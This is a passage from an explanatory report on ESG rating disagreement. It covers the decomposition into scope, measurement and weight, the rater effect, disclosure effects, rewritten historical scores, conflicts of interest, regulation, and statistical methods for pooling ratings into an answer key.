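| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
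|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Average of the 5 pairs with MSCI | 68% | 36% | −4% |
| Average of the 10 pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

MSCI scores how much an issue matters to each company. The other agencies have no equivalent scores, so MSCI's count as a difference in scope. Without MSCI, measurement would account for about two thirds of the disagreement. The 56% share for measurement therefore depends on which six agencies are in the sample.

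Comparing KLD with MSCI is a useful check on the method. MSCI owns KLD, and Berg and colleagues think the two ratings probably rest on very similar data. If the method works, measurement should contribute little to the gap between them, and it contributes only 17%. At the other extreme, Moody's ESG and Refinitiv assess much the same issues and weight them similarly, but give companies different scores.

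The share for weight is surprisingly small, given how different the agencies' priorities look. The three topics that matter most are climate risk management, product safety and executive pay in KLD's ratings, and diversity, environmental policy and labour practices in Moody's ESG's. But weights make little difference when a company's scores on different topics are similar. If a company scores 0.5 on everything, its rating is the same however an agency divides up the weight. The rater effect makes such similar scores more likely. Some differences in priorities also count as scope rather than weight, since an agency that ignores a topic in effect gives it zero weight.

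Berg and colleagues tested the result in several ways. When they replaced their 64 categories with 26 from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which sets reporting standards for companies, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. Measurement was also the largest source when they repeated the analysis with 2017 data, leaving out KLD.

Unlike the earlier results, a third check found scope as important as measurement, though weight still mattered little. This check is a regression that predicts one agency's rating from another's, then adds information about the first agency's topics, scores and weights to see how much each improves the prediction. The main method measures how much each part moves with the gap between ratings, while the regression measures how much each part helps to predict a rating. Because the causes of disagreement overlap, neither method is the only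 correct way to divide it up. Both methods find that weight plays a small role, so the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that measurement matters more than scope.

Instructions that told every rater which topics count, and how heavily, would remove scope and weight divergence. That is 44% of the disagreement among these agencies by the main method, and could be half or a little more by the regression method. In either case, a large part of the disagreement would remain.

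### Does measurement divergence mean factual error?

Measurement divergence accounts for 56% of the disagreement, but this does not necessarily mean that agencies get their facts wrong. Berg and colleagues encourage that reading when they call the divergence "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data". They consider it legitimate for agencies to differ over scope and weight, but see measurement divergence as a problem if ratings should rest on objective observations.

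But measurement divergence includes much more than factual error. Berg and colleagues define it as agencies measuring the same attribute with different indicators. If one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits, both figures could be accurate. A company whose employees stay for decades but often sue over pay would score well with the first agency and badly with the second. Which agency is right depends partly on what good labour practices are, and more accurate turnover data wouldn't resolve that question.

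Broader categories contain more of these disputes. For supply chains, Sustainalytics has 21 indicators, while S&P Global and MSCI have three each. For labour practices, Refinitiv has 16 and MSCI has one. Within these categories, the agencies choose different subtopics and give them different importance. Berg and colleagues would call such choices scope and weight if they were made between categories, but they count as measurement when made within one. They therefore expected measurement's share of the disagreement to rise when they switched to 26 broader categories, and it did.

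The worked example shows how much depends on the categories. Suppose that agency A's water score is about pollution and agency B's is about the amount of water a company uses. The researchers could reasonably treat these as two topics. Labour would then be the only topic that both agencies cover. If its common weight stays at 0.45, the parts change as follows:

| How the researchers sort water | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Gap |
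|---|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | −0.20 | +0.36 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Two topics | +0.30 | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Nothing about the company or the ratings has changed, but most of the disagreement that counted as measurement now counts as scope. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies, and scope would have accounted for all of the disagreement. They reasonably object that this would misrepresent agencies that assess many of the same subjects. Still, the 56% attributed to measurement depends partly on how they grouped indicators into categories.

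Agencies can also start from the same figure and give different scores, because most of them compare a company with its industry. Kim and colleagues give the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv classifies as a food and beverage company and MSCI as a tobacco company. A policy on smoking and health might look poor among food companies but good among cigarette makers. Even agencies that agree on the industry may compare a company with different rivals. S&P Global's tobacco group had nine companies in 2014, and MSCI's had 36.

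Some of this disagreement affects whole industries. Kim and colleagues compared the average ratings of 28 metal mining companies in 2014, on a scale where zero is the average for all companies. The miners' average was −1.14 at MSCI and +0.12 at S&P Global. Random errors about individual companies would mostly cancel out in an average of 28, so the agencies must have been treating the mining industry differently.

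Kim and colleagues used carbon emissions data from Refinitiv and S&P Global for 2020 to 2022 in a simulation. They reconstructed how each agency turns emissions figures into scores, then removed the differences one at a time. At first, differences in how the two agencies scored particular industries explained 3.09% of the variation in scores. This fell to 1.00% when the simulation applied Refinitiv's scoring method to both agencies' data, and to 0.11% when it also used the same peer groups. Nearly all of this kind of disagreement therefore came from the scoring method and the peer groups, and very little from differences in the emissions figures.

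The simulation covers only two agencies and only the part of their disagreement that runs along industry lines, which is a small share of the total variation. The reconstructed scores for S&P Global also matched the agency's real ones only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.74. In another version of the simulation, Kim and colleagues compared one agency's total emissions with the other's emissions relative to revenue, and the difference in figures became the largest source of disagreement. But that is a difference in definition too, since a large, efficient company can have both high total emissions and low emissions relative to its revenue.

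Kim and colleagues present peer groups and measurement as separate sources of disagreement. But in the decomposition by Berg and colleagues, differences in peer groups would mostly count as measurement, because agencies usually compare a company with its peers before publishing the indicator scores that go into the category averages.

Missing data can have a similar effect. If one agency has a figure for a company's water use and another has none, Berg and colleagues set the second agency's score to zero. They count the resulting gap as disagreement over measurement, although neither agency has recorded anything false.

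There is also good evidence that some of the disagreement is about plain facts. Companies join the UN Global Compact by committing to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and their membership is public record. The two agencies that record membership, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, correlate at 0.92 on it, but at only 0.59 on whether a company has separate people as chairperson and chief executive.

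Suppose that both agencies simply record yes or no, and that each records yes for half of the companies. A correlation of 0.92 would then mean that they disagree on one company in 25, and a correlation of 0.59 would mean that they disagree on about one in five. Even allowing for different dates and partial credit, one in five is a lot for a question that anyone can check in an annual report. Two agencies with the same view of sustainability could still disagree because one has an out-of-date list of chairpersons.

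The decomposition can't show how much of the 56% is factual error, because it can't separate an error from a different choice of indicator. Some errors also fall outside the 56%, so it isn't an upper limit on factual error. If agency A in the worked example is wrong about the company's lobbying, its mistake counts as scope, because no other agency scores lobbying. And if two agencies copy the same wrong emissions figure from a company's report, the mistake doesn't appear in the decomposition at all, because the agencies agree.

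Measuring factual error directly would require checking a sample of indicators against documents such as company filings and court records. Berg and colleagues advise researchers to work, ideally, with raw data that others can verify. Based on their results, the check could start with the five categories where measurement divergence has the largest effect on overall ratings: climate risk management, product safety, corporate governance, corruption and environmental management systems. The agencies also disagree strongly about environmental fines and staff turnover, but these categories carry so little weight that correcting their scores would hardly change the ratings.

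### Why raters agree less on the parts than on the whole

The agencies agree less about a company's water management or energy use than about its environmental record as a whole, though the narrower questions might seem easier to settle. Their scores for water correlate at 0.36 on average and their scores for energy at 0.38, compared with 0.53 for their environmental scores. Their overall ratings correlate slightly more strongly than their environmental scores, and much more strongly than their social and governance scores.

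Berg and colleagues found negative correlations between raters on some topics. Companies that Sustainalytics scores well on lobbying tend to score badly at Moody's ESG, and the same is true of Sustainalytics and Refinitiv on the rights of indigenous peoples. Raters agree more on some other narrow topics. The average correlation for environmental policy is 0.55, perhaps because it is fairly easy to see whether a company has a policy.

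Berg and colleagues suggest two reasons why agencies generally agree more on overall scores than on individual topics. An agency may be strict on one topic and lenient on another, so its differences with other agencies partly cancel when it adds up the scores. Or each topic score may be a noisy measure of some underlying quality of the company, and the noise would average out in the overall score. They also considered whether they had mistakenly put similar indicators in different categories, which would make agreement on topics look too low. They couldn't rule this out completely, but the correlations changed little when they used the 26 broader categories.

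Noise that averages out can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that a single quality lies behind all of a company's environmental scores, and that each agency's errors on one topic are unrelated to its errors on the next. If two agencies' scores correlate at 0.37 on each topic, then averaging only two topics would raise the correlation to

(2 × 0.37) ÷ (1 + 0.37) = 0.54

and averaging ten topics would raise it to about 0.85. The agencies' environmental scores draw on more than two topics, but they correlate at only 0.53. So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Water and energy may be largely separate achievements, so that adding them up doesn't bring out any common quality. Or an agency may make similar errors on many topics, as the rater effect would lead us to expect, and errors that point the same way don't cancel.

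The higher agreement on overall ratings is therefore weak evidence that those ratings are accurate. Some of it may come from a real quality of the company that raters detect despite the noise, but some may come from differences that happen to offset each other, as they do for agencies A and B. An experimenter would get almost the same result using either agency's overall rating as the answer key, but opposite results using their ratings on water. This is a problem for any oversight method that breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones and expects experts to agree on each.

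## Why raters score the same topic differently

Suppose a company's true score is 50 on each of four topics. Agency A gives it 60, 40, 55 and 45, while agency B gives it 60 on all four. Agency A's errors are random, so an error on one topic doesn't help to predict the error on the next. Agency B's error is systematic because it recurs on every topic. Agency A's errors cancel out when its scores are averaged, but agency B's average is still 10 points too high.

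Differences in how ESG agencies score the same topic account for over half of their disagreement, and some of these differences are systematic. Systematic differences are harder to fix than random errors. A second analyst at the same agency would probably catch a mistyped figure, but if a score results from the agency's rules, the second analyst might apply those rules to the same data and get the same score.

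### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues looked for systematic error by checking whether an agency's scores for a company move together across topics. They ran regressions on scores for the topics the agencies share to see how much of the variation they could explain.

Berg and colleagues first ran a regression with a dummy variable for each company. It predicts each score as the company's average across all agencies and topics, and explains 22% of the variance. They then added a dummy for each pairing of a company with an agency, so that the prediction becomes the average score that agency gives that company. This raises the explained share to 38%.

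A company may treat its workers well and still pollute, so a repeat of the comparison used a dummy variable for each pairing of a company with a topic. The rise was almost the same.

| Information in the regression | Without company-agency dummies | With them | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Company and its record on each topic | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Under the rater effect, an agency that scores a company's human rights record higher than other agencies do will probably score its product safety higher too. Leniency toward every company wouldn't produce this pattern, because putting the scores on a common scale removes that leniency.

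The true effect may be smaller than 0.15. Adding thousands of dummy variables to a regression raises the share of variance it explains, even when the scores are noise. If the regressions cover 924 companies, six agencies and the ten topics that all six score, and the published figures aren't corrected for this, chance would account for roughly a third of each rise. That would leave an effect of about 0.10, which is still substantial.

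Berg and colleagues also tested how few topics they needed to reproduce each agency's overall rating. For S&P Global, 10% of the topics explain 75% of the rating. This could be because the remaining topic scores mostly repeat the same general opinion of the company, or because S&P Global gives a few topics most of the weight. KLD and MSCI show the weakest links between topics.

Biased judgement is one possible cause of the rater effect. An agency may assign its analysts to companies rather than to topics, so one person scores a company's human rights record, labour practices and community relations. Scoring each of these requires some discretion, and a good general impression of the company could raise every score. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, add that ESG information reaches analysts in no fixed order, so what they learn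 early may affect how they interpret the rest.

But an agency's procedures could produce the same pattern even if its analysts are unbiased. In discussions with S&P Global, Berg and colleagues learned that some raters send companies a questionnaire and won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank, however well it performs. A company that skips half the questions then loses points on many topics. An agency that relies on public documents wouldn't penalise the company for those blanks.

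Berg and colleagues did not identify the cause of the rater effect, but an agency could find out which explanation is right by giving each topic to a different analyst who can't see the other scores. If general impressions cause the effect, it should shrink. If the questionnaire rule does, the effect should persist and be largest for companies that leave many questions blank. In that case, a score for water management partly measures a company's willingness to answer questions, which makes the score less valid even when analysts are careful.

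### Does more disclosure reduce disagreement?

Christensen and colleagues found that ESG rating agencies disagree more about companies that publish more information. If a lack of information caused the disagreement, the agencies should agree more about these companies. Credit rating agencies do follow that pattern, disagreeing more often about opaque borrowers.

The study uses ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters (whose ratings later became Refinitiv's) and Sustainalytics for 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. It measures disagreement about a company by the standard deviation of its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures disclosure with a Bloomberg score that rises with the amount of ESG data a company publishes.

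The average disagreement was 12.3 points. In a comparison of each company with itself over time, controlling for its average rating, size, profitability and other factors, one standard deviation more disclosure went with 1.41 points more disagreement, an increase of about 11%. This association came mainly from environmental and social disclosures, while governance disclosures contributed little.

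Companies partly choose what to disclose, so some other change in a company might cause both its disclosure and raters' disagreement about it. Christensen and colleagues therefore studied countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After a mandate, disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to disagreement about other companies. They advise caution because many of the affected companies come from a few countries.

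Their explanation is that agencies treat missing information in similar ways. Some analysts said they assume a company performs badly if it doesn't report on an issue that its industry normally covers. If hardly anyone in the industry reports on the issue, analysts probably assume the company is average. Once a company publishes figures, analysts have to decide which ones matter and what counts as good. If it discloses only the rate of injuries that cause lost working time, every agency will probably use that rate. But if it also discloses deaths, lost workdays and compensation claims, the agencies can choose different measures.

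For example, the software company Workday published a 98-page sustainability report for 2015, up from 54 pages. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental score, MSCI lowered it, and Sustainalytics left it unchanged. All three raised the company's social score.

In a later summary of their work, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi separate inputs, such as having a diversity policy, from outcomes, such as the percentage of employees who are women. Agencies disagree more about outcomes than inputs, and disclosure widens the disagreement about outcomes in particular. This supports their explanation, because most people can agree that a diversity policy is better than none, but it is less obvious what percentage of women deserves a high score.

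If this is right, agreement among agencies about a company that discloses little is poor evidence that its ratings are accurate, because the agencies may be making the same assumption.

However, Christensen and colleagues' measure of disagreement may exaggerate it for some companies. They put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 but didn't equalise their spread, and Thomson Reuters's ratings have a standard deviation of 24.5, compared with 9.8 for Sustainalytics. A company that both agencies placed one standard deviation below average would get about 26 from Thomson Reuters and 47 from Sustainalytics. At one standard deviation above average, it would get about 75 and 67. This could explain why they found disagreement to be greatest for the lowest-rated companies, next greatest for the highest-rated and smallest in the middle. It could also explain part of the disclosure result, if companies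 that disclose more move towards the extremes of Thomson Reuters's more spread-out ratings.

*ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a review of 51 papers by Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues, concludes that companies' disclosures can reduce disagreement, depending on the features of the disclosure and the institutions around it. Raters disagree less about American companies that choose to publish an ESG report, especially when an outside firm has checked it. A checked report may settle questions of fact, whereas mandatory disclosure may mostly produce new figures that agencies don't yet know how to judge.

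In their 2026 study of peer groups, Kim and colleagues also found more disagreement where companies disclose less. Agencies disagree more about whole industries when the companies are private or are in countries where a few owners typically hold most of a company's shares. Kim and colleagues infer that agencies rely on industry benchmarks when they know little about a company. Christensen and colleagues expected such shortcuts to make agencies agree. But agencies that compare a company with different peers can give it different scores, even if they all assume it is average for its industry because it discloses little. Kim and colleagues' finding about disclosure concerns only disagreement along industry lines, so it could be true without contradicting what Christensen and colleagues found.

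There is little evidence that disclosure rules alone make ratings converge. *Companies’ ESG performance under soft and hard regulation environment* compares the ratings of the 50 largest listed companies in each of five countries. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the average divergence was 48 points in Japan, 72 in the United States and 82 in China. Germany also had high divergence, despite compulsory disclosure. Japan, which had the lowest divergence, has a voluntary code of conduct for rating agencies.

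If the ratings run from 0 to 100, an average gap of 82 between two agencies is barely possible, so the reported figures may be sums of the gaps between all three pairs of agencies. Five countries are also too few to show that Japan's code caused the difference, rather than something else about its companies.

### Missing data and rewritten scores

When a company doesn't publish a figure, agencies have to estimate it or apply a rule. Trucost, for example, estimated most of its emissions figures. Berg, Jay and colleagues think such estimates are sensible for calculating the world's total emissions but question whether regulators should rely on them. Errors for individual companies may partly cancel in a world total, but an analyst rating one company needs that company's figure to be right.

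The way an agency treats missing data can also change which company scores higher. Suppose an agency asks ten yes-or-no questions. Company X gives six good answers and leaves four questions blank, while company Y answers all ten and gives seven good answers. Company X scores higher if the agency ignores blanks, but company Y scores higher if blanks count as bad answers.

| Score for a blank | Company X | Company Y |
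|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In April 2020, Refinitiv made this change from 0.5 to 0 to encourage disclosure. It also introduced new weights for each industry and applied the new method to past years. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared scores for 2011 to 2017 downloaded in September 2018 with scores for the same companies and years downloaded two years later. The median score had fallen by 18%, and the median environmental score by 44%. Only 70% of the entries in the top tenth were the same in both versions.

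Refinitiv had announced the new method, but scores kept changing afterwards. Between two downloads six weeks apart, in February and March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed. Most of the changes were small, and the top tenth of companies was almost identical in both versions. Only 6% of companies had any change in their underlying data, so Berg, Fabisik and Sautner attribute most of the rewriting to changes in how Refinitiv combined the data. Some of it may be less deliberate, because Refinitiv ranks companies against others in their industry or country, so correcting one company's data can shift the scores of many others.

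They also suspect a commercial motive. Investors want ratings that predict which shares will do well, so an agency benefits if its past scores appear to have done so. In the original data, companies' combined environmental and social scores had no clear relationship with their later share returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

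The new link with returns doesn't prove intent. Scoring blanks as zero favours companies that disclose a lot, and their shares may have done well in those years for other reasons. But an investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten scores would find profits that nobody could have made at the time.

Rewriting past scores creates a similar problem when ratings serve as an answer key. Suppose a developer had trained an AI system in 2018 to identify the companies in Refinitiv's top tenth, and the system had learned to do this perfectly. If the developer checked its picks against the 2020 scores for the same companies and years, about 30% would appear wrong, even though neither the system nor the companies' past conduct had changed.

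Whether the new answer key is better depends on why it changed. Correcting a wrong emissions figure improves the key, and a system that repeated the old figure should lose marks. A new rule for missing data changes the question, so the old answer may still be correct for the old question. A revision that uses later information, such as how a company's shares performed, makes the test unfair to anyone who answered without that information.

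An experimenter who saves a dated copy of the ratings and the method can at least tell these cases apart. In January 2021, Refinitiv began selling access to past versions of its scores. A saved copy makes a test repeatable, but the ratings in it may still be wrong.

### Commercial ties and ownership

Most of the direct evidence on conflicts of interest concerns the agencies' owners. Credit rating agencies, which charge borrowers for their own ratings, have bought several ESG agencies. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that an ESG agency owned by a credit rating agency tends to inflate the scores of companies that pay its owner for credit ratings. Having investors pay for ESG ratings was supposed to avoid this conflict, but it can still arise through the parent company.

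A rater's ownership may also affect its scores. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner cite Tang and colleagues (2020), who found that MSCI gave higher scores to companies linked to it through shared institutional investors. Favouritism could explain this, but so could investors choosing to hold companies that MSCI already rates highly. To separate these explanations, researchers need to see whether scores rise after a link forms.

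A commercial tie could also contribute to the rater effect. An agency that favours a client may raise the client's scores on many topics, and this would look the same in the data as an analyst's good impression. Berg and colleagues mention financial incentives as a possible cause but do not test for them.

Competition might limit such biases. Kim and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that the established agencies disagreed less after Sustainalytics entered the market in 2010. They take this as a sign that competition improved the ratings. The established agencies may instead have moved their ratings closer together to avoid standing out, which would increase agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

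### What regulators require

EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires rating agencies to obtain authorisation. Agencies already active in the EU had until 2 November 2026 to apply, so supervision is at an early stage. Agencies must publish their methods and data sources, explain how they estimate missing data, and state whether a rating covers risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance scores must disclose the weight of each.

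To limit conflicts of interest, the regulation also bars an agency from selling consulting services or issuing credit ratings through the same legal entity that produces its ESG ratings. Another company in the same group can still offer these services, so the rule doesn't eliminate the incentive Li and colleagues describe, although agencies must manage and disclose such conflicts.

By design, the regulation lets agencies choose their own methods, and public authorities may not interfere with a rating's content. Two agencies can therefore comply fully and still give the same company opposite scores for water.

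The United Kingdom is taking a similar approach more slowly. Legislation passed in 2025 brings ESG ratings under the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, from 29 June 2028. The authority proposed rules on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest in December 2025, and planned to issue the final version in late 2026. The proposed rules don't prescribe a common method either. Until 2028, British agencies can follow a voluntary code of conduct.

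This is close to what Berg, Jay and colleagues recommend. They want regulators to standardise what companies disclose, but not how agencies rate them. They also want a common set of topic headings, so that investors could easily replace one agency's water score with another's. Neither regime requires common headings. Without them, users can read each agency's method but still have to match up the topics themselves, as Berg and colleagues did with 709 indicators.

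### What better information and procedures could fix

Better information would help most with plain facts. Audited company reports could replace many estimated emissions figures, and an agency could correct an outdated list of chairpersons by checking annual reports. Dated archives would let users see when a score changed and why.

Better procedures could reduce some systematic errors. An agency could assign analysts to topics instead of companies, and keep its sales staff away from the analysts. But an agency might defend the questionnaire rule as a fair penalty for secrecy. Dropping the rule would bring the agency's scores closer to those of its competitors, but whether it should depends on whether openness is part of good ESG performance.

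Agencies can also disagree because they compare a company with different peers. Kim and colleagues examined revisions in 2014, 2016 and 2018 to a widely used system for sorting companies into industries. Disagreement along industry lines rose for companies in the affected industries, which suggests that a shared classification would help. But agencies would still have to decide whether to compare a company only with its own industry, and more information about the company wouldn't resolve disagreements over that choice. For example, two agencies could have the same audited injury rate for a mine, but one could give it a high score because other mines are more dangerous, while the other gives it a low score because most workplaces are safer.

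## Whether pooling the ratings reveals a shared truth

An investor who can't tell which of two agencies has scored a mine correctly could average their scores. An experimenter could do the same to turn several agencies' ratings into a single answer key. Both would be hoping that the agencies are trying to measure the same thing, so that the average comes closer to it than any single agency's score.

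### Averaging out the noise

The case for averaging treats each rating as a company's true performance plus noise, which partly cancels if the agencies' errors are unrelated. Psychologists have long used the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they make it longer. It also gives the reliability of the average of k raters whose ratings correlate at r:

reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

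The six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* have an average correlation of 0.54, so the reliability of their average is

(6 × 0.54) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.54) = 3.24 ÷ 3.70 = 0.88

The average of these six agencies' ratings should correlate at about 0.88 with the average of ratings from six more agencies of the same kind.

The formula follows from splitting the variance of the ratings into true performance and noise. Suppose each agency's ratings have a variance of 1. If the agencies' errors are unrelated, their ratings correlate only because of the companies' true performance, so true performance must account for 0.54 of the variance and noise for the other 0.46. Averaging six ratings leaves the 0.54 unchanged but divides the noise by six, to about 0.08. True performance then makes up 88% of the average's variance. This share is the reliability, and its square root is the average's correlation with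 true performance.

| Agencies in the average | Reliability | Correlation with true performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

These figures assume that everything the agencies' ratings have in common reflects true performance. Suppose instead that true performance accounts for only 0.40 of the variance, and that another 0.14 is an error all six agencies make, perhaps because they believe the same flattering company reports. Their ratings still correlate at 0.54, and the formula still gives 0.88, but true performance makes up only 65% of the variance in the average. Even with thousands of agencies, that share could not exceed 0.40 ÷ 0.54, or 74%. Because the correlations are identical in both cases, we can't tell from the ratings alone which case we are in.

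### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A simple average gives every agency the same influence, although some are presumably more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy without an answer key. Their example was a set of anaesthetists' judgements about patients' fitness for surgery. The method works on labels rather than continuous scores, so ESG ratings would first have to become labels such as "good" and "poor". It then goes through these steps:

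1. Guess the true label of each company, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more influence to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Suppose half of all companies are good, and the method estimates that agency A is right 90% of the time and agencies B and C 60% of the time. A labels a company good, while B and C label it poor. If the company is good, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is poor, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The company is therefore four times as likely to be good as poor, even though two of the three agencies call it poor.

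The method assumes that every company has one true label, that raters make mistakes independently of one another given that label, and that each rater is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones. Shared mistakes can badly distort the results. Suppose that C simply copies B. Since B and C always agree, the labels that best fit the data are B's. The method then estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right only 58% of the time, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

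A pool of ESG ratings that included both MSCI and Moody's would count MSCI twice, because Moody's is switching to MSCI's scores. Even if no agency copied another's scores, the method would misjudge an agency with different priorities. If agency A cares about emissions while B and C care about working conditions, the method would count A's disagreement with them as error.

### Using some ratings to correct others

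*ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022), a working paper last revised in July 2024, uses the ratings to estimate how much noise each one contains. It covers seven agencies and 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020. It leaves out KLD and adds ISS and Truvalue Labs, which relies heavily on algorithms that process online information. The average correlation between the agencies' ratings is only 0.36. With seven agencies, the Spearman-Brown formula would give the average of their ratings a reliability of 0.80.

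The paper examines whether companies with better ESG performance have higher share returns. Noise in the ratings hides such a link, because some of the differences between companies' ratings don't reflect any real difference. With V for the variance of true performance and N for the variance of the noise,

estimated effect = true effect × V ÷ (V + N)

Suppose V and N are both 1, and one extra point of true performance raises returns by 0.5. A regression of returns on agency A's ratings will then estimate the effect as 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.25, half its true size.

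A second agency's ratings can correct this by serving as what statisticians call an instrument. If agency B's errors are unrelated to A's, the two agencies' ratings move together only because of true performance, and their covariance is 1. If B's errors are also unrelated to returns, B's ratings have a covariance of 0.5 with returns. Dividing one by the other recovers the true effect:

corrected effect = Cov(returns, B) ÷ Cov(A, B) = 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5

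The size of the correction also shows how noisy A's ratings are. Here the share of noise is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 50%.

Berg, Koelbel and colleagues made this correction for each agency in turn, using the other agencies as instruments. The median correction multiplied the estimated effect by 2.1, which corresponds to a noise share of about 52%. The shares for individual agencies range from 23.7% to 98.5%, the latter for Truvalue Labs. Earlier accounts of the research gave a higher figure. Berg, Jay and colleagues put the noise at more than 60% of the total score, and the November 2021 version of the Berg, Koelbel and colleagues paper concluded that standard estimates were about 60% too low.

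The correction can also produce new ratings by predicting each agency's ratings from the other agencies' ratings. When the predicted ratings replace the originals, more than half of the companies in MSCI's top fifth drop out of it, as do more than half of those in the bottom fifth. An answer key made from the corrected ratings would therefore differ greatly from one made from MSCI's own.

In simulations, the method did better than simple averaging. One simulation had a true effect of 0.5, with one very noisy rating and three better ones. The noisy rating alone gave an estimate of 0.06, the average of all four gave 0.31, and the method gave 0.53. Averaging did worse partly because it gave the noisiest rating as much influence as the others. Berg, Koelbel and colleagues still advise against discarding noisy ratings. Truvalue Labs's scores, for example, hardly predict returns by themselves,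 but they help to predict the other agencies' scores.

### Do the agencies make the same mistakes?

The correction depends on the agencies' errors being unrelated, which Berg, Koelbel and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They consider shared errors the most probable threat to their method, since agencies may use similar data and fill in missing figures in similar ways. Habits peculiar to one agency, such as general leniency towards a particular company, are less of a problem because they don't make that agency's errors resemble the others'.

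Shared errors would make the ratings look more accurate than they are, because the method would count those errors as true performance. If A's and B's errors had a covariance of 0.5 in the example above, the covariance of their ratings would be 1.5 instead of 1. The corrected effect would be 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, and the estimated share of noise would be 25% when the real share is 50%.

With several agencies, the assumption is partly testable. If the instruments are all sound, different ones should give the same corrected effect. When the results differed too much, the researchers dropped instruments one at a time until the rest were consistent. They nearly always had to drop Moody's ESG, whose ratings correlate at 0.75 with those of ISS, and they think shared errors are the most likely reason. They also tried two instruments at a time, and only 71 of the 315 combinations passed.

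However, the test can't detect an error that affects all the ratings equally, because every instrument then produces the same wrong estimate. Berg, Koelbel and colleagues regard this as a rare coincidence, since the errors would have to match exactly. But agencies draw on the same company reports, and a misleading report could push all their scores in the same direction by roughly similar amounts. To detect that, researchers would need a source that doesn't depend on the company's own reporting.

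Some evidence also suggests that the agencies aren't all measuring the same thing. If noise is a property of the rating, its share should be about the same whatever outcome researchers study. The paper repeats the analysis with return on equity, a measure of profitability.

| Agency | Noise share, using share returns over one month | Noise share, using return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | 50% | 73% |
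| Refinitiv | 67% | 23% |

These shares come from the corrections the paper reports for each agency. The estimates are imprecise, and the paper warns against generalising from them. But MSCI's ratings look less noisy than Refinitiv's when judged by one outcome and much noisier when judged by the other. Each rating may contain something unique that matters for only one outcome, so some of the "noise" may be information about a different aspect of the company.

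The ratings have something in common, because each agency's ratings can be predicted very well from the others', but what they share may not be ESG performance. Good managers could raise both ratings and returns, as the researchers point out. Money also flowed into ESG funds during these years, and the funds may have pushed up the prices of highly rated shares by buying them. High ratings would then go with high returns even if the agencies were wrong about the companies.

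### Checking ratings against pollution, fines and news

Other researchers have compared ratings with outcomes closer to what the ratings are supposed to measure. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007; journal version 2009) compared KLD's environmental ratings of 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003 with data on toxic emissions, fines and major spills. KLD recorded seven possible environmental "concerns", such as hazardous waste, and seven "strengths", such as pollution prevention.

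Among companies of similar size in the same industry, each additional concern was associated with nearly three times the emissions and, two years later, 69% higher fines. The strengths had no clear relationship with any of the outcomes. Even companies that KLD praised for preventing pollution did not pollute significantly less afterwards.

Much of what the concerns predicted could already be predicted from the companies' records. Once Chatterji, Levine and Toffel controlled for past emissions, an additional concern was associated with only 33% higher emissions. Past emissions, together with a company's size and industry, explained about 83% of the variation in later emissions, and adding all fourteen KLD ratings raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers conclude that KLD was not making the best use of public data. They compare this result with more than a hundred studies,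 in fields from medical diagnosis to college admissions, in which simple rules based on objective data nearly always beat rules that added subjective judgement.

KLD's success at identifying heavy polluters also depended on how the researchers defined a heavy polluter. KLD had flagged 81% of the companies with the highest total emissions, but only 53% of those with the highest emissions relative to sales. The ratings would have been much less useful to an investor who wanted to avoid companies that pollute a lot for their size.

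This study tested one agency, so it can't show whether pooling helps. *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) tested the average rating from several agencies. These were MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, according to a summary by Mirova. The paper compared each company's average rating with the tone of later ESG news about it, as scored by a Truvalue Labs algorithm. Companies with higher average ratings later had more positive news, and the tone improved steadily from the lowest-rated fifth to the highest.

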